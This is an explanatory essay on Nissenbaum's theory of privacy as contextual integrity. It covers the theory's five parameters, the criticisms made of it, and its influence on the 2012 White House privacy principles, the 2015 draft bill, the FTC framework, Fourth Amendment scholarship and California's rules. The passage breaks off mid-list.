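# The influence of contextual integrity on privacy policy, law and engineering

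## What contextual integrity says about privacy

Contextual integrity is the theory that people have privacy when information about them flows in ways that fit the legitimate norms of the social setting, and lose it when a flow breaks those norms. For example, patients keep their privacy when they describe their symptoms to a doctor, but lose it if the doctor sells the description to a marketing company. Helen Nissenbaum, who works on the ethics of information technology, introduced the theory in a law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and set it out in full in a book, *Privacy in Context* (2010). The word "context" has since entered American privacy policy, notably in the White House's 2012 principle of Respect for Context, though policies that use the word may not adopt the whole theory.

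### The problem of privacy in public

Contextual integrity grew out of a puzzle about why people objected, on privacy grounds, to the recording and sharing of information that nobody was hiding. The leading theories of privacy had trouble explaining these objections. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) described growing resentment of businesses and others who record people in their everyday commercial and public lives, then pass the records on, usually for a fee or a favor. Her 2004 article called these practices public surveillance, and its examples included shopper cards, closed-circuit television and biometrics.

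Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of course slides on the article, quotes two older definitions of privacy. Charles Fried defined it as the control we have over information about ourselves, and Ruth Gavison defined it as a limit on other people's access to us. Neither definition is much help to someone walking down a street, whom everyone can already see. Protecting only "sensitive" facts doesn't help either, because a license plate or a box of cereal is hardly sensitive.

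Electronic road tolls show what these accounts miss. They completely changed the flow of information about drivers, although one could argue that a radio tag on the windshield exposes nothing new because drivers are in plain view at a toll plaza either way. Nissenbaum compared cash and electronic tolls in an essay also titled *Privacy in Context*, which came out between the article and the book. A collector who took cash did not know who the driver was, and would remember a vehicle vaguely if at all. The tag sends an identity number to a central database that holds past trips and credit card details, keeps them permanently, and makes them available to many people besides the collector.

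*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes another problem with defining privacy as secrecy. Every useful exchange of information then counts as a loss of privacy, so privacy has to be "traded off" against security, convenience, public health and nearly everything else. A great deal of sharing involves no such loss if privacy is instead defined as appropriate flow.

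### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

A social context is a sphere of life, such as healthcare, education or politics, with its own roles, activities, purposes and values. The idea draws partly on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different spheres have different standards of justice. An informational norm is a rule about which flows of personal information are appropriate in a context. It may be a statute or something people just know, like not asking coworkers what they earn. Someone who would resent that question from a coworker will give a landlord proof of income without feeling wronged.

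Contexts are distinct from places and technologies. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that the internet spans many contexts with different privacy rules, because people bank, worship, flirt and look up diseases there.

Nissenbaum's 2004 article described two kinds of norms. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that norms of appropriateness covered what kind of information a person may reveal in a setting, such as one's physical condition to a doctor, but not one's salary. Norms of distribution covered where the information could go from there. Later attempts to write the norms in formal logic showed that the type of information worked as another variable in the same rule, so Nissenbaum merged the two kinds. The book has one kind of norm, with five parameters: data subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission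 principle.

The last of these, the transmission principle, is the least familiar. It is the condition under which information flows, and Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, likens it to a sluicegate. In her example, someone applies to a bank for a mortgage and signs a waiver that allows the bank to obtain a credit report from Equifax, a credit bureau. The applicant is the data subject, the bureau is the sender and the bank is the recipient. The information type is the fields in the credit report, and the transmission principle is "with the subject's signed waiver".

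Nothing in this example violates the ordinary norms of lending. Nissenbaum stops there, but changing one parameter and keeping the other four the same makes the example more useful.

| Parameter | In the mortgage | Changed to | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The applicant | The applicant's sister, who has no part in the loan | Inappropriate, even if she signs. If she guarantees the loan, her role changes and the flow becomes routine. |
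| Sender | The credit bureau | A former husband who kept a copy | Doubtful. He saw the report as a spouse, and nobody holds him to a standard of accuracy. |
| Recipient | The bank | A dating site | Inappropriate to most people. Credit reports exist for judging borrowers. |
| Information type | A credit report | A medical record | Inappropriate, although a diagnosis may well bear on whether the applicant can repay. |
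| Transmission principle | The applicant's signed waiver | Sale by the bureau without the applicant's knowledge | Inappropriate, although the same bank ends up with the same report. |

These judgments fit present-day lending in a country like the United States. People elsewhere might judge some of the cases differently, which the theory allows because norms belong to particular societies. But the theory requires every parameter to be specified. "Banks may see credit reports" could describe the original case or the secret sale, and people who disagree about such a sentence may be imagining different flows.

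In every change in the table except the last, which alters the waiver, the data subject has signed, yet the flow still looks wrong or at least doubtful. This is a problem for the theory that privacy is control. It is just as common for information to flow without the subject's consent, and few people would say that this alone violates privacy. Courts compel witnesses to testify, the law requires taxpayers to report their earnings, and police with a warrant need a judge's authorization, not the suspect's. Consent is one transmission principle among several, including confidentiality, purchase, legal compulsion and reciprocity (friends exchange confidences, while patients do not expect to hear their doctor's). Nissenbaum concludes that the control theory mistakes one aspect of the right to privacy for the whole of it.

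### How to judge a flow that breaks a norm

New technology often breaks informational norms, and sometimes the result is better than what it replaced. Contextual integrity therefore treats a broken norm as only a prima facie violation, which calls for further evaluation. The evaluator identifies which parameters have changed between the old and new information flows, then compares the flows in three layers: the interests of the people affected, general moral and political values, and the purposes and values of the context itself.

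When a hospital moves its paper files into an electronic system that many more people can open, patients may get faster treatment. They may also be embarrassed, or lose a job offer when an employer learns of an illness. Employers would like to hire the healthiest candidates, and drug marketers would like to find customers. In Nissenbaum's view, many privacy debates get no further than weighing such interests against each other.

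When considering general values, the evaluator has to ask whether the new system is fair, a question that a sum of costs and benefits leaves out. One group may bear the risks while another gets the benefits. The system may also shift power from patients to insurers or make discrimination easier.

Unlike most other theories of privacy, contextual integrity judges flows of information by the purposes and values of their context. Healthcare exists to cure and prevent disease and to relieve pain, and Nissenbaum lists patient autonomy, equal access, frugality and non-discrimination among its values. If patients fear that their records will reach the wrong people, some will lie to their doctors, switch from one doctor to another, or stay away. This harms their own health and, if they have a contagious disease, the health of others. Confidentiality therefore serves medicine as well as the individual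 patient, and an employer's interest in hiring healthy staff carries little weight by comparison.

The same reasoning can justify sharing information against a patient's wishes. A doctor may report an infection to public health officials, for example, because the report helps contain the disease, which is also a purpose of healthcare. Voting rules also depend on their purpose. Citizens vote in secret so that nobody can bully or bribe them, while their representatives vote in the open because accountability matters more there than protection from pressure.

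### Is the theory conservative?

Contextual integrity measures new practices against existing norms, so it seems to favor whatever already exists. Nissenbaum raised this objection in the essay that preceded the book, and granted that it had some force. In 2019 she still called the approach conservative, because it gives entrenched norms the benefit of the doubt. She argues that such norms probably reflect a settled compromise among people with different interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, because some norms survive only because they suit the powerful.

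The evaluation answers the charge that the theory opposes change as such. A record system that gets the right file to an emergency room in seconds breaks old norms of access, but it could easily pass. Practices that are never evaluated are harder cases. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022) points out that a technology can deepen an existing imbalance of power without breaking any norm, so nothing triggers an evaluation. He was responding to a proposal to apply the theory to technology in general, and his example is coal plants, but the point about power also applies to privacy.

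Slow change causes a similar problem. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that a company can loosen its data practices in steps too small to provoke anyone, with each step becoming the norm by which people judge the next. He is predicting what would happen if courts adopted the theory, so there are no cases to check this against. But Nissenbaum concedes in her book that the framework "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that well-established contexts would be sturdy enough to resist such shifts.

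Nissenbaum's 2019 revision partly addresses this problem. Evaluators no longer need to compare an information flow with an older practice. They can map any flow and assess it directly in terms of interests, values and purposes. This lets them criticize long-standing norms, including norms that have drifted, but only if someone thinks to examine them.

The result will then depend heavily on the context's purpose. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, follows the sociologist James Rule in doubting that reasonable people would agree on that purpose. She notes that American healthcare runs largely as a market, and that one could argue its dominant values are efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to patients quickly. By that standard, wide sharing of medical records looks much better than it did above. Nissenbaum accepts that purposes are often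 the most disputed feature of a context, though she insists that they define it. Relying on purposes, as she does to answer the charge of conservatism, makes an evaluation less bound to existing norms but more dependent on who gets to state the purposes.

### The rules already in place

American privacy policy rested on the fair information practice principles, or FIPPs, when the theory of contextual integrity appeared, and mostly still does. The principles go back to a 1973 report by the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which aimed to even the balance of power between organizations that kept computerized records and the people in them. Most privacy codes since then, including the OECD's international guidelines, contain some version of the principles.

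The purpose specification principle requires an organization to state why it is collecting personal data by the time it collects it. The use limitation principle then restricts the organization to the stated purposes, or compatible ones, unless the person consents or the law authorizes another use.

Neither principle determines which purposes are acceptable. Nissenbaum, building on the legal scholar Fred Cate's call for limits on what counts as a legitimate purpose, writes that "the data collector, at will, may specify purpose". The mortgage bank could announce that it collects credit reports "to assess loans and to market our partners' products", and selling the applicant's details to those partners might then fall within the permitted use. Other principles have the same weakness. A rule to collect only necessary data means little when the collector decides what the data are necessary for,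 and even the right level of security depends on the purpose. Nissenbaum acknowledges attempts to fix this, including an opinion on purpose limitation from the European Union's data protection advisers.

Online, companies usually put such principles into practice through notice and consent. A company publishes a privacy policy, and people who use the service count as having agreed to it. Nissenbaum says this approach appeals because it resembles control over one's information and fits the idea of a free market in which people exchange personal data for services. But people do not read the policies, and shortening them would not solve the problem. A policy that described every flow would be too long to understand, while one short enough to read would omit important details, such as who the business partners are and what they receive. She calls this the transparency paradox. Surgical patients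 also sign forms they only half understand, but medical training, licensing and professional codes help protect them, while people online have to rely on consent alone.

The older principles include use limitation, which governs what a recipient does with information after getting it. The five parameters leave this out, since they describe only how information passes from one party to another. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalizing the theory, urged her to add use as a parameter because American health and financial privacy rules often refer to it. By 2019 she was coming around to the idea. One company can buy another and acquire all its data, even where the rules would have restricted or forbidden a transfer between the two.

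## "Respect for context" in the White House privacy proposals of 2012 and 2015

In February 2012 the Obama administration published *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, a plan to protect personal data in parts of the economy that federal privacy statutes did not cover. Those statutes applied to particular fields, such as healthcare, banking and education, and left out much of what companies collected online. The plan contained a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. Six closely resembled the older fair information practice principles, but the third, Respect for Context, looked new.

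The bill of rights had no legal force. The administration asked Congress to enact it, and in the meantime the Commerce Department would bring companies, advocates and academics together to write codes of conduct. Companies could choose whether to adopt a code. If they did, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could hold them to it.

### What the principle required

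Respect for Context gave consumers a right to expect that companies would handle their information in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data". A company was supposed to keep to purposes that fit both its relationship with the consumer and the context of the original disclosure, unless the law required otherwise. It could go beyond those purposes if it offered "heightened" transparency and choice, which meant giving people prominent notice of the other use and an easy way to act on that notice. The same condition applied if the company thought of the new use only after collecting the data.

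The White House illustrated this with an imaginary mobile game that lets players save their progress. The company collects the unique identifier of each player's phone for this feature. Collecting it may well fit the context, particularly if the company uses the identifier for nothing else, but the company should still consider whether a less widely linkable identifier would work. If it passes the identifiers to other companies for behavioral advertising, which targets people based on their tracked online activity, it should notify players and let them prevent the disclosure.

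Under contextual integrity, the second flow differs from the first because it has a new recipient and is not needed for the save function. An evaluator would then ask whose interests it serves and whether it is fair to the players. The White House asked only for notice and a chance to refuse. If a player ignores the notice, the advertisers still receive the identifier, so the player's protection depends on a kind of notice that few people read.

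Under the principle of respect for context, companies could infer consent to many common practices. When a customer placed an order, for example, an online retailer could infer consent to give the customer's address to a shipper, because delivery requires it. Companies could also infer consent to fraud prevention, analysis of how people use a service, and most marketing to their own customers. The White House reasoned that such marketing is familiar and visible, and that customers who dislike it know whom to complain to and can leave. It added that the principle "does not foreclose any particular ad-based business models".

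The report came closest to Nissenbaum's reasoning when it encouraged advertising companies not to collect or use data to decide who gets jobs, credit or insurance, on the grounds that such uses conflict with the purposes of advertising. Here the administration judged a use by the purpose of the activity that produced the data, and did not suggest that a notice would fix the problem. However, it did not require companies to comply.

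### The evidence of Nissenbaum's influence

Footnote 21 of the report cites Nissenbaum's book, a comment she filed with Kenneth Farrall and Finn Brunton on an earlier Commerce Department paper, and seven other comments, including ones from AT&T, Google, Intel and the Online Publishers Association. The commenters all thought context mattered, but for different reasons. Nissenbaum and her coauthors recommended it as a source of "baseline substantive constraints on data practices". AT&T wanted "flexible and contextualized codes of practice", and Google wanted principles flexible enough to suit different kinds of data. The footnote is weak evidence about whose idea the drafters followed, because it cites both commenters who hoped context would tighten the rules and commenters who hoped it would loosen them.

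The main text traces the principle to purpose specification and use limitation, two older principles under which a company states its purposes and then keeps to them. The White House said it had adapted them by adding "a substantive standard to guide companies' decisions". Nissenbaum had criticized purpose specification for lacking such a standard. The resemblance suggests her influence, but Fred Cate had made much the same criticism before her.

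The best evidence comes from Cameron Kerry, who led the task force that developed the bill of rights. Kerry (2018), in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today*, called Respect for Context "an important conceptual leap" and wrote that its emphasis "derives from the insight of information technology thinker Helen Nissenbaum". But four years earlier, in *Comments of Cameron F. Kerry*, a submission to the Commerce Department, he traced the principle to purpose specification and did not mention her. He praised the principle for its flexibility, because it allowed a company to use data in a way it had never specified if consumers would expect that use.

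The two accounts are compatible, because the drafters could have started from the old principle and revised it with her idea in mind. Kerry was in a position to know whether they did, but he credited her six years after the report, and for an insight about context. The report does not ask companies to specify the five parameters of a flow or to test it against the purposes and values of a social context.

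The wording is also narrower than the theory. It refers to the context in which "consumers provide the data", but the president's science advisers pointed out that sensors and data brokers often collect data about people without involving them. Kerry agreed in 2014 that the language might need to change. Contextual integrity covers these cases because it treats the data subject and the sender as separate parameters.

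### Nissenbaum's four readings of "context"

Nissenbaum admired much of the report but worried about how officials would apply it. In *Comments on National Telecommunications and Information Administration Report*, Nissenbaum (2012) asked the Commerce Department to convene separate groups for separate contexts, such as education, retail and online information services. Google might belong to several groups, as a search engine in one and an advertiser in another. She expected a single code for everyone to sink to the lowest common denominator. She also wanted each group to set basic norms that would bind every company in its context, including those that didn't take part, and to leave only the stricter codes voluntary.

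The department started instead with mobile apps, a category defined by technology. Nissenbaum later accepted the resulting guidelines as a baseline, but argued that an exercise tracker like Fitbit and a ride service like Uber should each also follow norms suited to what they do. The Associated Press' *White House drafts privacy bill, consumers push for more* (2015) reported that it was unclear how many companies, if any, had put the guidelines into practice.

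In her 2015 article on the principle, Nissenbaum called context "a mercilessly ambiguous term" and identified four readings of it in the debate around the report. She tested them on a federal wiretapping statute that lets phone companies intercept or use the content of calls only for limited purposes, such as providing the service and protecting their property. The table shows what each reading would have allowed if lawmakers had relied on it.

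| Context as | What sets the rules | What a phone company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technology platform | Whatever the system makes possible | Intercept and use any call that the network lets it intercept |
| Business model | Whatever the company expects to profit from | Scan calls for customers' commercial interests, or sell access to the calls |
| Sector or industry | Practices common to the industry | Probably somewhat less, because companies want to keep their customers and hold competitors to the same rules |
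| Social domain | Norms that serve the purposes of the contexts in which people talk | Roughly what the statute allows |

She argued that the readings in the first two rows give no reason to stop phone companies from doing the things listed there, not that the companies would do them. For instance, once web users could delete tracking cookies, trackers turned to workarounds such as browser fingerprinting, which recognizes a browser by its technical characteristics. Nobody could object to this if whatever the technology permits is appropriate. The business reading has the same weakness as purpose specification, since each company would define its own context.

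Industry-wide rules could be an improvement, but the dominant companies would probably write them, so the information industry would be regulating itself. Nissenbaum noted that a broader idea of sectors that included politics, religion and family life would come close to her own reading. In her view, only the social domain gives regulators a standard from outside the business. People use phones for intimate talk, political organizing and scientific collaboration, and all of these would suffer if callers expected the phone company to listen. She therefore proposed adding "social" to the principle, so that companies would have to act consistently with the social context in which consumers provide data.

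The extra word would rule out the most permissive readings but leave the rest of the principle unchanged, so a company could still depart from the social context by giving prominent notice and a choice. Some cases would remain hard to settle. A mobile game presumably belongs to recreation, but Nissenbaum concedes that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life.

### The 2015 draft bill

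The White House released its proposed *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* on February 27, 2015, a few months before Nissenbaum's article appeared. The bill defined context as "the circumstances surrounding a covered entity's processing of personal data". Covered entities were mainly companies, but also nonprofits. The definition listed eleven factors and left room for others. Ten of the eleven correspond, at least loosely, to four of the five parameters of contextual integrity.

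| Parameter | Related factors in the draft bill | What the factors leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Users' age and sophistication; any privacy preferences the company knows about | People who never used the company's services |
| Sender | How often individuals deal directly with the company; the nature and history of those dealings | Who supplied the data, if the individual did not |
| Recipient | None | Who receives the data from the company |
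| Information type | Data the company would foreseeably process to provide a service, to improve or market it, or as customary business records; how far the data are exposed to public view; how far they are obscured | Whether the data are, say, medical or financial |
| Transmission principle | What reasonable users understand about the company's practices, including from its notices | Conditions such as confidentiality |

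The eleventh factor covers the company's range of goods and services, their benefits and their brand names, and matches none of the parameters. The list's most serious omission is the recipient, because the mobile game became a problem only when the identifier went to someone new. The list also omits the purposes and values of a social context. It describes a company's dealings with its customers, so it is closest to the business reading that Nissenbaum rejected.

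Under the bill, a company would first have asked whether its processing was "reasonable in light of context". If it was, the section on Respect for Context did not apply. The bill presumed that processing was reasonable if it fulfilled an individual's request.

A company whose processing failed this test had to carry out a privacy risk analysis, reviewing its data sources, information flows, business partners and uses for anything that might cause emotional distress or physical, financial or professional harm. The company considered recipients only at this stage, after finding its own conduct unreasonable. It then had to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, including giving people well-timed notice and a way to limit their exposure.

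The bill let a company skip the heightened notice and control for data analysis supervised by an FTC-approved Privacy Review Board. The board had to find that providing notice and control was impractical, that the analysis would probably bring substantial benefits beyond the company, that the company had taken reasonable steps to limit the risks, and that the likely benefits outweighed the remaining risks. If unreasonable analysis led to adverse actions against a number of people, such as denials of credit, the company also had to check for disparate impact by race, sex, age and other characteristics. This duty has something in common with the questions about fairness in Nissenbaum's evaluation.

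A separate section limited all collection, retention and use of data to what was reasonable in light of context. Exceptions weakened this otherwise strong rule. A company could avoid it by offering the heightened notice and control or by working under a review board, and it did not apply to "customary business records". The law firm OFW Law wrote in its *Privacy Update* that it was hard to think of data that would not fit that description.

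In the mobile game example, the players' protection depended on the first step. The game's maker could mention advertisers in its privacy notice and then argue that reasonable users understood the practice. If the argument succeeded, players would get only the ordinary notice and controls that the bill required of companies in general, but if it failed, they would get roughly what the 2012 report had recommended. Under the bill, the context included a company's own notices, so a company could change the context by rewriting them.

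### Reactions to the bill

Consumer advocates objected above all to the power this gave companies. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Coalition Finds Obama Proposal Lacking*, groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that a company could limit people's control over their data by deciding that its own practices were reasonable in context. The FTC could have challenged such a decision, but only afterward and under a vague standard. Senior FTC officials did not want to enforce the proposal on those terms. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Live from IAPP Global Privacy Summit in D.C* (2015), Jessica Rich, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called the requirements "fuzzy" and described the long definition of context as an obstacle.

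The privacy consultant Bob Gellman credited Nissenbaum with the idea of context and thought it useful for explaining why people's privacy concerns seem inconsistent, but he did not think it worked as a legal standard. He pointed out that a patient who pays a doctor with a debit card leaves traces in health, insurance, bank and payment records, and can hardly know which rules apply to each. Contextual integrity would treat these as separate flows with different recipients, so the objection applies more to the bill, which had no factor for recipients, than to the theory.

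Gellman's point about data brokers is harder to answer. Brokers have bought and sold personal information for decades without asking anyone, so the established context already favors them, and he expected the bill to cement that advantage. This is the charge of conservatism again, applied to a real industry. Nissenbaum's reply to that charge depends on evaluating entrenched practices, which the bill did not require. Gellman preferred laws like the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets detailed limits on who may use credit reports and for what. Nissenbaum had also asked for substantive rules fitted to particular sectors, so the two were closer on policy than his criticism suggests.

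Gellman compared the review boards to a show trial because he expected companies to appoint and pay their own. The draft left that question open and directed the FTC, when writing rules for the boards, to consider how independent they should be. But FTC commissioner Julie Brill also worried, according to The Christian Science Monitor, that a data broker or advertising network could assemble its own version of a board, "and off they go".

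Business groups mostly disliked the bill too. *White House privacy bill taking fire from all sides*, published by the privacy profession's trade association, IAPP, quoted the head of the Internet Association, who said the bill "casts a needlessly imprecise net". The Consumer Electronics Association feared it would hurt innovation, although Microsoft welcomed it as the start of a conversation. The advertising industry saw no need for a new law, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Advocates Say White House Privacy Proposal Filled With Loopholes* (2015). The bill's vagueness bothered both sides, because advocates expected companies to exploit it and companies could not tell what the law would demand. Advocates and several Democrats in Congress also objected that the bill would override stronger state laws.

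Congress did not pass the bill. Kerry, who had left the government before its release, wrote in 2018 that it "did not get much traction". *Bridging the Gaps* (Kerry, Morris and colleagues, 2020) described a later push for comprehensive privacy legislation as stalled. Kerry still defended Respect for Context in 2018, but he thought the seven principles had needed a simple rule to guide their application. He proposed that companies should put the interests of the people the data are about ahead of their own, an idea he drew largely from the law of trusts.

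## The Federal Trade Commission's context test and the debate in legal scholarship

The FTC published its own privacy framework in March 2012, a month after the White House plan. It used context more narrowly than the plan did, to determine when a company should offer people a choice about their data. An earlier staff draft, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2010), had tried to do this with a list.

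### From a list to a standard

The FTC staff wanted to make notice and consent less of a burden. A privacy policy could run to 100 screens on a phone, more than anyone was likely to read. If companies stopped asking about things that nobody minds, people might pay attention to the choices that remained. The staff therefore named five "commonly accepted practices" for which companies would not need to offer consumers a choice: fulfilling orders, internal operations, preventing fraud, complying with the law or serving a public purpose, and first-party marketing (marketing to a company's own customers). For example, a shop could give a frequent buyer of diapers a coupon for baby formula without first asking to use her purchase records.

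Some practices on the Federal Trade Commission staff's list are obvious from the transaction, so a company can infer consent. The staff considered others, such as fraud prevention, widely accepted or necessary for public policy. For any practice not on the list, such as selling purchase records to a data broker, the staff called for companies to offer a clear choice when the customer was deciding.

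Businesses objected that the list was too rigid. They said it would freeze current practice and stigmatize any new use of data outside it. Consumer groups thought the categories were too loose. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that "internal operations" could include improving a product. A mapping app might then record its users' precise locations every day and keep the data long after it had given them directions.

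In its final report, *Recommendations for Businesses and Policymakers* (2012), the FTC accepted that the list could be both too narrow and too broad, and replaced it with the context-of-the-interaction standard. Under this standard, a company need not offer a choice if its practice is consistent with the context of the transaction or with its existing relationship with the consumer, or if the law requires or specifically authorizes the practice. The FTC kept the five practices as examples of what would usually meet the standard. A website redesign counts as an internal operation, but a product improvement that sends more customer data to other companies does not.

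Microsoft had suggested asking simply whether consumers would reasonably expect a use of their data. The FTC called expectations an "inherently subjective" test and preferred "more objective factors" in the consumer's relationship with the business. But the two approaches are closer than they seem, because the FTC's also depends on what consumers understand. For example, a company that shares data with an affiliate must offer a choice unless the connection between the two companies is clear to consumers, perhaps because they use the same brand. It is generally hard to judge whether a use of data fits a relationship without asking what the people in it expect.

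### The car dealer and the running shoes

The FTC illustrated the standard with a dealership that collects a buyer's details when it sells a car. Three months later, the dealership mails the buyer a coupon for a free oil change. Two years later, it might announce a sale on the type of tires that came with the car, or send information about new models. These uses fit the purchase and the dealership's relationship with the buyer, so it need not offer a choice. But if the dealership sells the details to a data broker, which adds them to a profile for sale to marketers, the sale doesn't fit the purchase or the relationship, and the buyer should have a choice.

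Retargeting by online retailers is a harder case. A shopper looks at running shoes on a sporting goods site, leaves without buying, and then sees that retailer's ad for running shoes while reading the weather forecast on another site. The FTC did not treat this as first-party marketing like the dealer's coupon, even though the shopper chose to visit the retailer's site. The retailer is a third party on the weather site and has to track the shopper from one site to the other, so the FTC concluded that it should offer a meaningful choice.

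A change of medium doesn't matter by itself. A store may text a coupon to someone who bought something at the counter, since the message still comes from a company the customer has dealt with. The problem arises when a company tracks its customers' dealings with others. A search engine can therefore show ads that match a search on its own site, but it should offer a choice before using its advertising network to track the searcher across the web.

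### The dealer under contextual integrity

Contextual integrity also distinguishes the dealer's coupon from the sale to the broker, but bases the distinction on who passes what information to whom.

| Parameter | Oil-change coupon | Sale to a data broker |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The buyer | The buyer |
| Sender | The buyer, at the time of purchase | The dealer |
| Recipient | The dealer | The broker, and later its marketing clients |
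| Information type | Contact details and the car purchased | The same details, which the broker adds to a wider profile |
| Transmission principle | Provided in order to buy a car and look after it | Sold without the buyer's knowledge |

When the dealer sends a coupon to an address it already has, there is no new flow of information. The FTC's test has an advantage here because it covers what a company does with the data it holds, which the five parameters of contextual integrity leave out. When the dealer sells the data, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change, so the sale is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity.

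Under the FTC's framework, the dealer offers the buyer a choice and can sell the data to a broker if the buyer doesn't object. But the buyer's agreement would not be enough under contextual integrity. The data sale would probably still fail when judged by the purposes of selling and maintaining cars, since a dealer can do both without it.

The FTC's test also helps little once the data leave the dealer. It depends on a company's relationship with the consumer, and a broker usually has none. The FTC dealt with brokers separately. It supported a law that would let people see what brokers hold about them, and it suggested a central website where brokers would identify themselves and explain their practices.

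Suppose the dealer instead buys information from the broker to find out which of its customers could afford a more expensive car. Under contextual integrity, this would be a new flow, with a new sender and new types of information. The FTC agreed that such purchases, known as data enhancement, were unlikely to pass its own context test, because they did not fit the consumer's relationship with the company. But it did not ask the company to offer a choice, which it thought would be impractical and costly. It relied instead on companies collecting less data and disclosing their sources, and on the choice that consumers should have had when another company first shared their data.

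In other places the framework went beyond the basic test. It applied a similar context standard to how much data companies collected, and the FTC noted that a wallpaper app does not need its users' locations. The FTC also said that companies should generally get express consent before using sensitive data, such as health information, even to market to their own customers. This consent standard depends on the type of information, which the basic test does not mention.

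### The claim about Nissenbaum's fingerprints

Soon after the FTC released its final report, Nextgov's *The philosopher whose fingerprints are all over the FTC's new approach* introduced readers to a profile of Nissenbaum in The Atlantic. It credited her with "a vital role" in changing how regulators thought about consumer data, and cited the report's 85 uses of the word "context" as one measure of her success.

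The count is weak evidence, because the word "context" has many ordinary uses. The FTC wrote of "the mobile context" and "the online context", and told companies to offer choices "at a time and in a context" in which people made decisions about their data. The last phrase means little more than asking at the right moment. The first two treat context as a technology platform, which is one of the readings Nissenbaum rejects.

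The FTC mostly cites people other than Nissenbaum. Its staff's 2010 draft cites dozens of academics, advocates and executives who spoke at the agency's three privacy roundtables or sent comments, but not her. In the passage that sets out the new standard, the FTC compares it to suggestions from Microsoft and from trade associations for the cable and drug industries. In a footnote, the agency adds that the standard is consistent with the White House's principle of Respect for Context.

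Nissenbaum's ideas may still have reached the FTC through the White House. The agency's staff worked closely with the Commerce Department on their two privacy projects, and Kerry, who led the department's task force, later credited her with the insight behind Respect for Context. This is plausible, but only part of her theory would have reached the FTC this way, since the agency's standard mentions neither the recipient nor the transmission principle, although several of its examples involve a new recipient.

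### Legal force and later use

The framework was not binding. The FTC described it as best practices and a guide for Congress, and said that any part going beyond existing law was not meant as a template for enforcement. The agency could still sue a car dealer that promised to keep buyers' details private and then sold that information, because that would be deceptive. A dealer that sold the information without making such a promise or offering buyers a choice would fall short of the framework but would not necessarily break the law.

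FTC Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted to publish the 2010 draft for comment but dissented from the final report. In his statement on the draft, he pointed out that the FTC had challenged deceptive privacy notices but had never challenged a company for failing to offer a particular kind of choice. He wanted the agency to enforce clear notices more strictly instead of adopting an untested framework.

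The FTC's staff used the test again in a 2015 report on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices that connect to the internet. In their example, the manufacturer of a smart oven could use records of a customer's baking to improve the temperature sensor, or to recommend its other products, without offering the customer a choice. By the same reasoning as for the car dealer, it should offer a choice before sharing the data with a broker or an advertising network.

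### Expectations of privacy under the Fourth Amendment

Some legal scholars have tried to use more of the theory than the FTC did, for example by applying it to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether the police intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no such expectation in his bank records because he had revealed the information to the bank.

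Andrew Selbst argued in *Contextual Expectations of Privacy* (2013) that courts should use contextual integrity to decide which expectations are reasonable. He criticized them for relying on binary distinctions, such as whether information is secret or something happened indoors. He argued that the Court decided *Miller* wrongly because customers give information to a bank for banking, and passing it to the police breaks the norms under which they gave it. The police could still obtain the records with a warrant, which is a transmission principle most people accept.

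Courts already ask what society expects, so they could adopt the proposal without a new statute. But the problem of slow change is worse here than in consumer privacy. If the police routinely collected bank records, people would come to expect it, and the government could weaken a constitutional right by ignoring that right for long enough. Selbst's approach can guard against this only if judges evaluate the new norm as well as observe it, which would require them to decide what banking is for.

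The Supreme Court has since moved in a similar direction. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's phone location records from a phone company. Contextual integrity supports that result, but the Court reasoned from how revealing the records are and how hard it is to avoid creating them. It also left *Miller* in place. The Court therefore agreed with Selbst to some extent about outcomes, but there is little sign that it adopted the theory.

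### Is context too vague for a legal rule?

Gellman's complaint that patients cannot tell which privacy rules apply to them can also be made about the theory as a whole, because people need to know in advance what the law allows. Someone who buys a car with a loan arranged by the dealer is shopping and borrowing at the same time, and may be buying insurance too. Two judges could choose different contexts, or agree on the context and disagree about its norms. In his statement on the FTC draft, William Kovacic, another commissioner, asked the related questions of how policymakers should identify mainstream consumer expectations and when the default rules should rest on something else. The 2012 standard left both questions largely open.

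One reply is that the law already uses vague standards, such as the reasonable person test in negligence and the ban on "unfair" practices that the FTC itself enforces. Such standards become clearer as courts and agencies apply them. The FTC began to clarify its context standard in 2012 by giving its views on retargeting, affiliates and coupons sent by text message, which are much more informative to a company than the standard alone. However, voluntary guidance does not lead to the court decisions that would develop it further.

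A more modest reply is that the theory should guide the people who write the rules. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, requires credit bureaus to take reasonable steps to ensure that anyone who receives a report has a permissible purpose. The rule specifies the sender, the information type and the conditions for receiving it, and a bureau can comply without deciding what lending is for. The act dates from 1970, before Nissenbaum developed her theory, but it shows that specific rules about information flows can work. This reply is the better one, although legislators would still have to agree on each context's purposes, which is difficult.

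### California's test of reasonable expectations

California has made a similar idea binding. Its privacy statute limits companies to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose of collection, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which they collected the data. Regulations that took effect in 2023 add that the original purpose must match consumers' reasonable expectations. They list five factors:

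- the relationship between the consumer and the business
- the type, nature and amount of personal information
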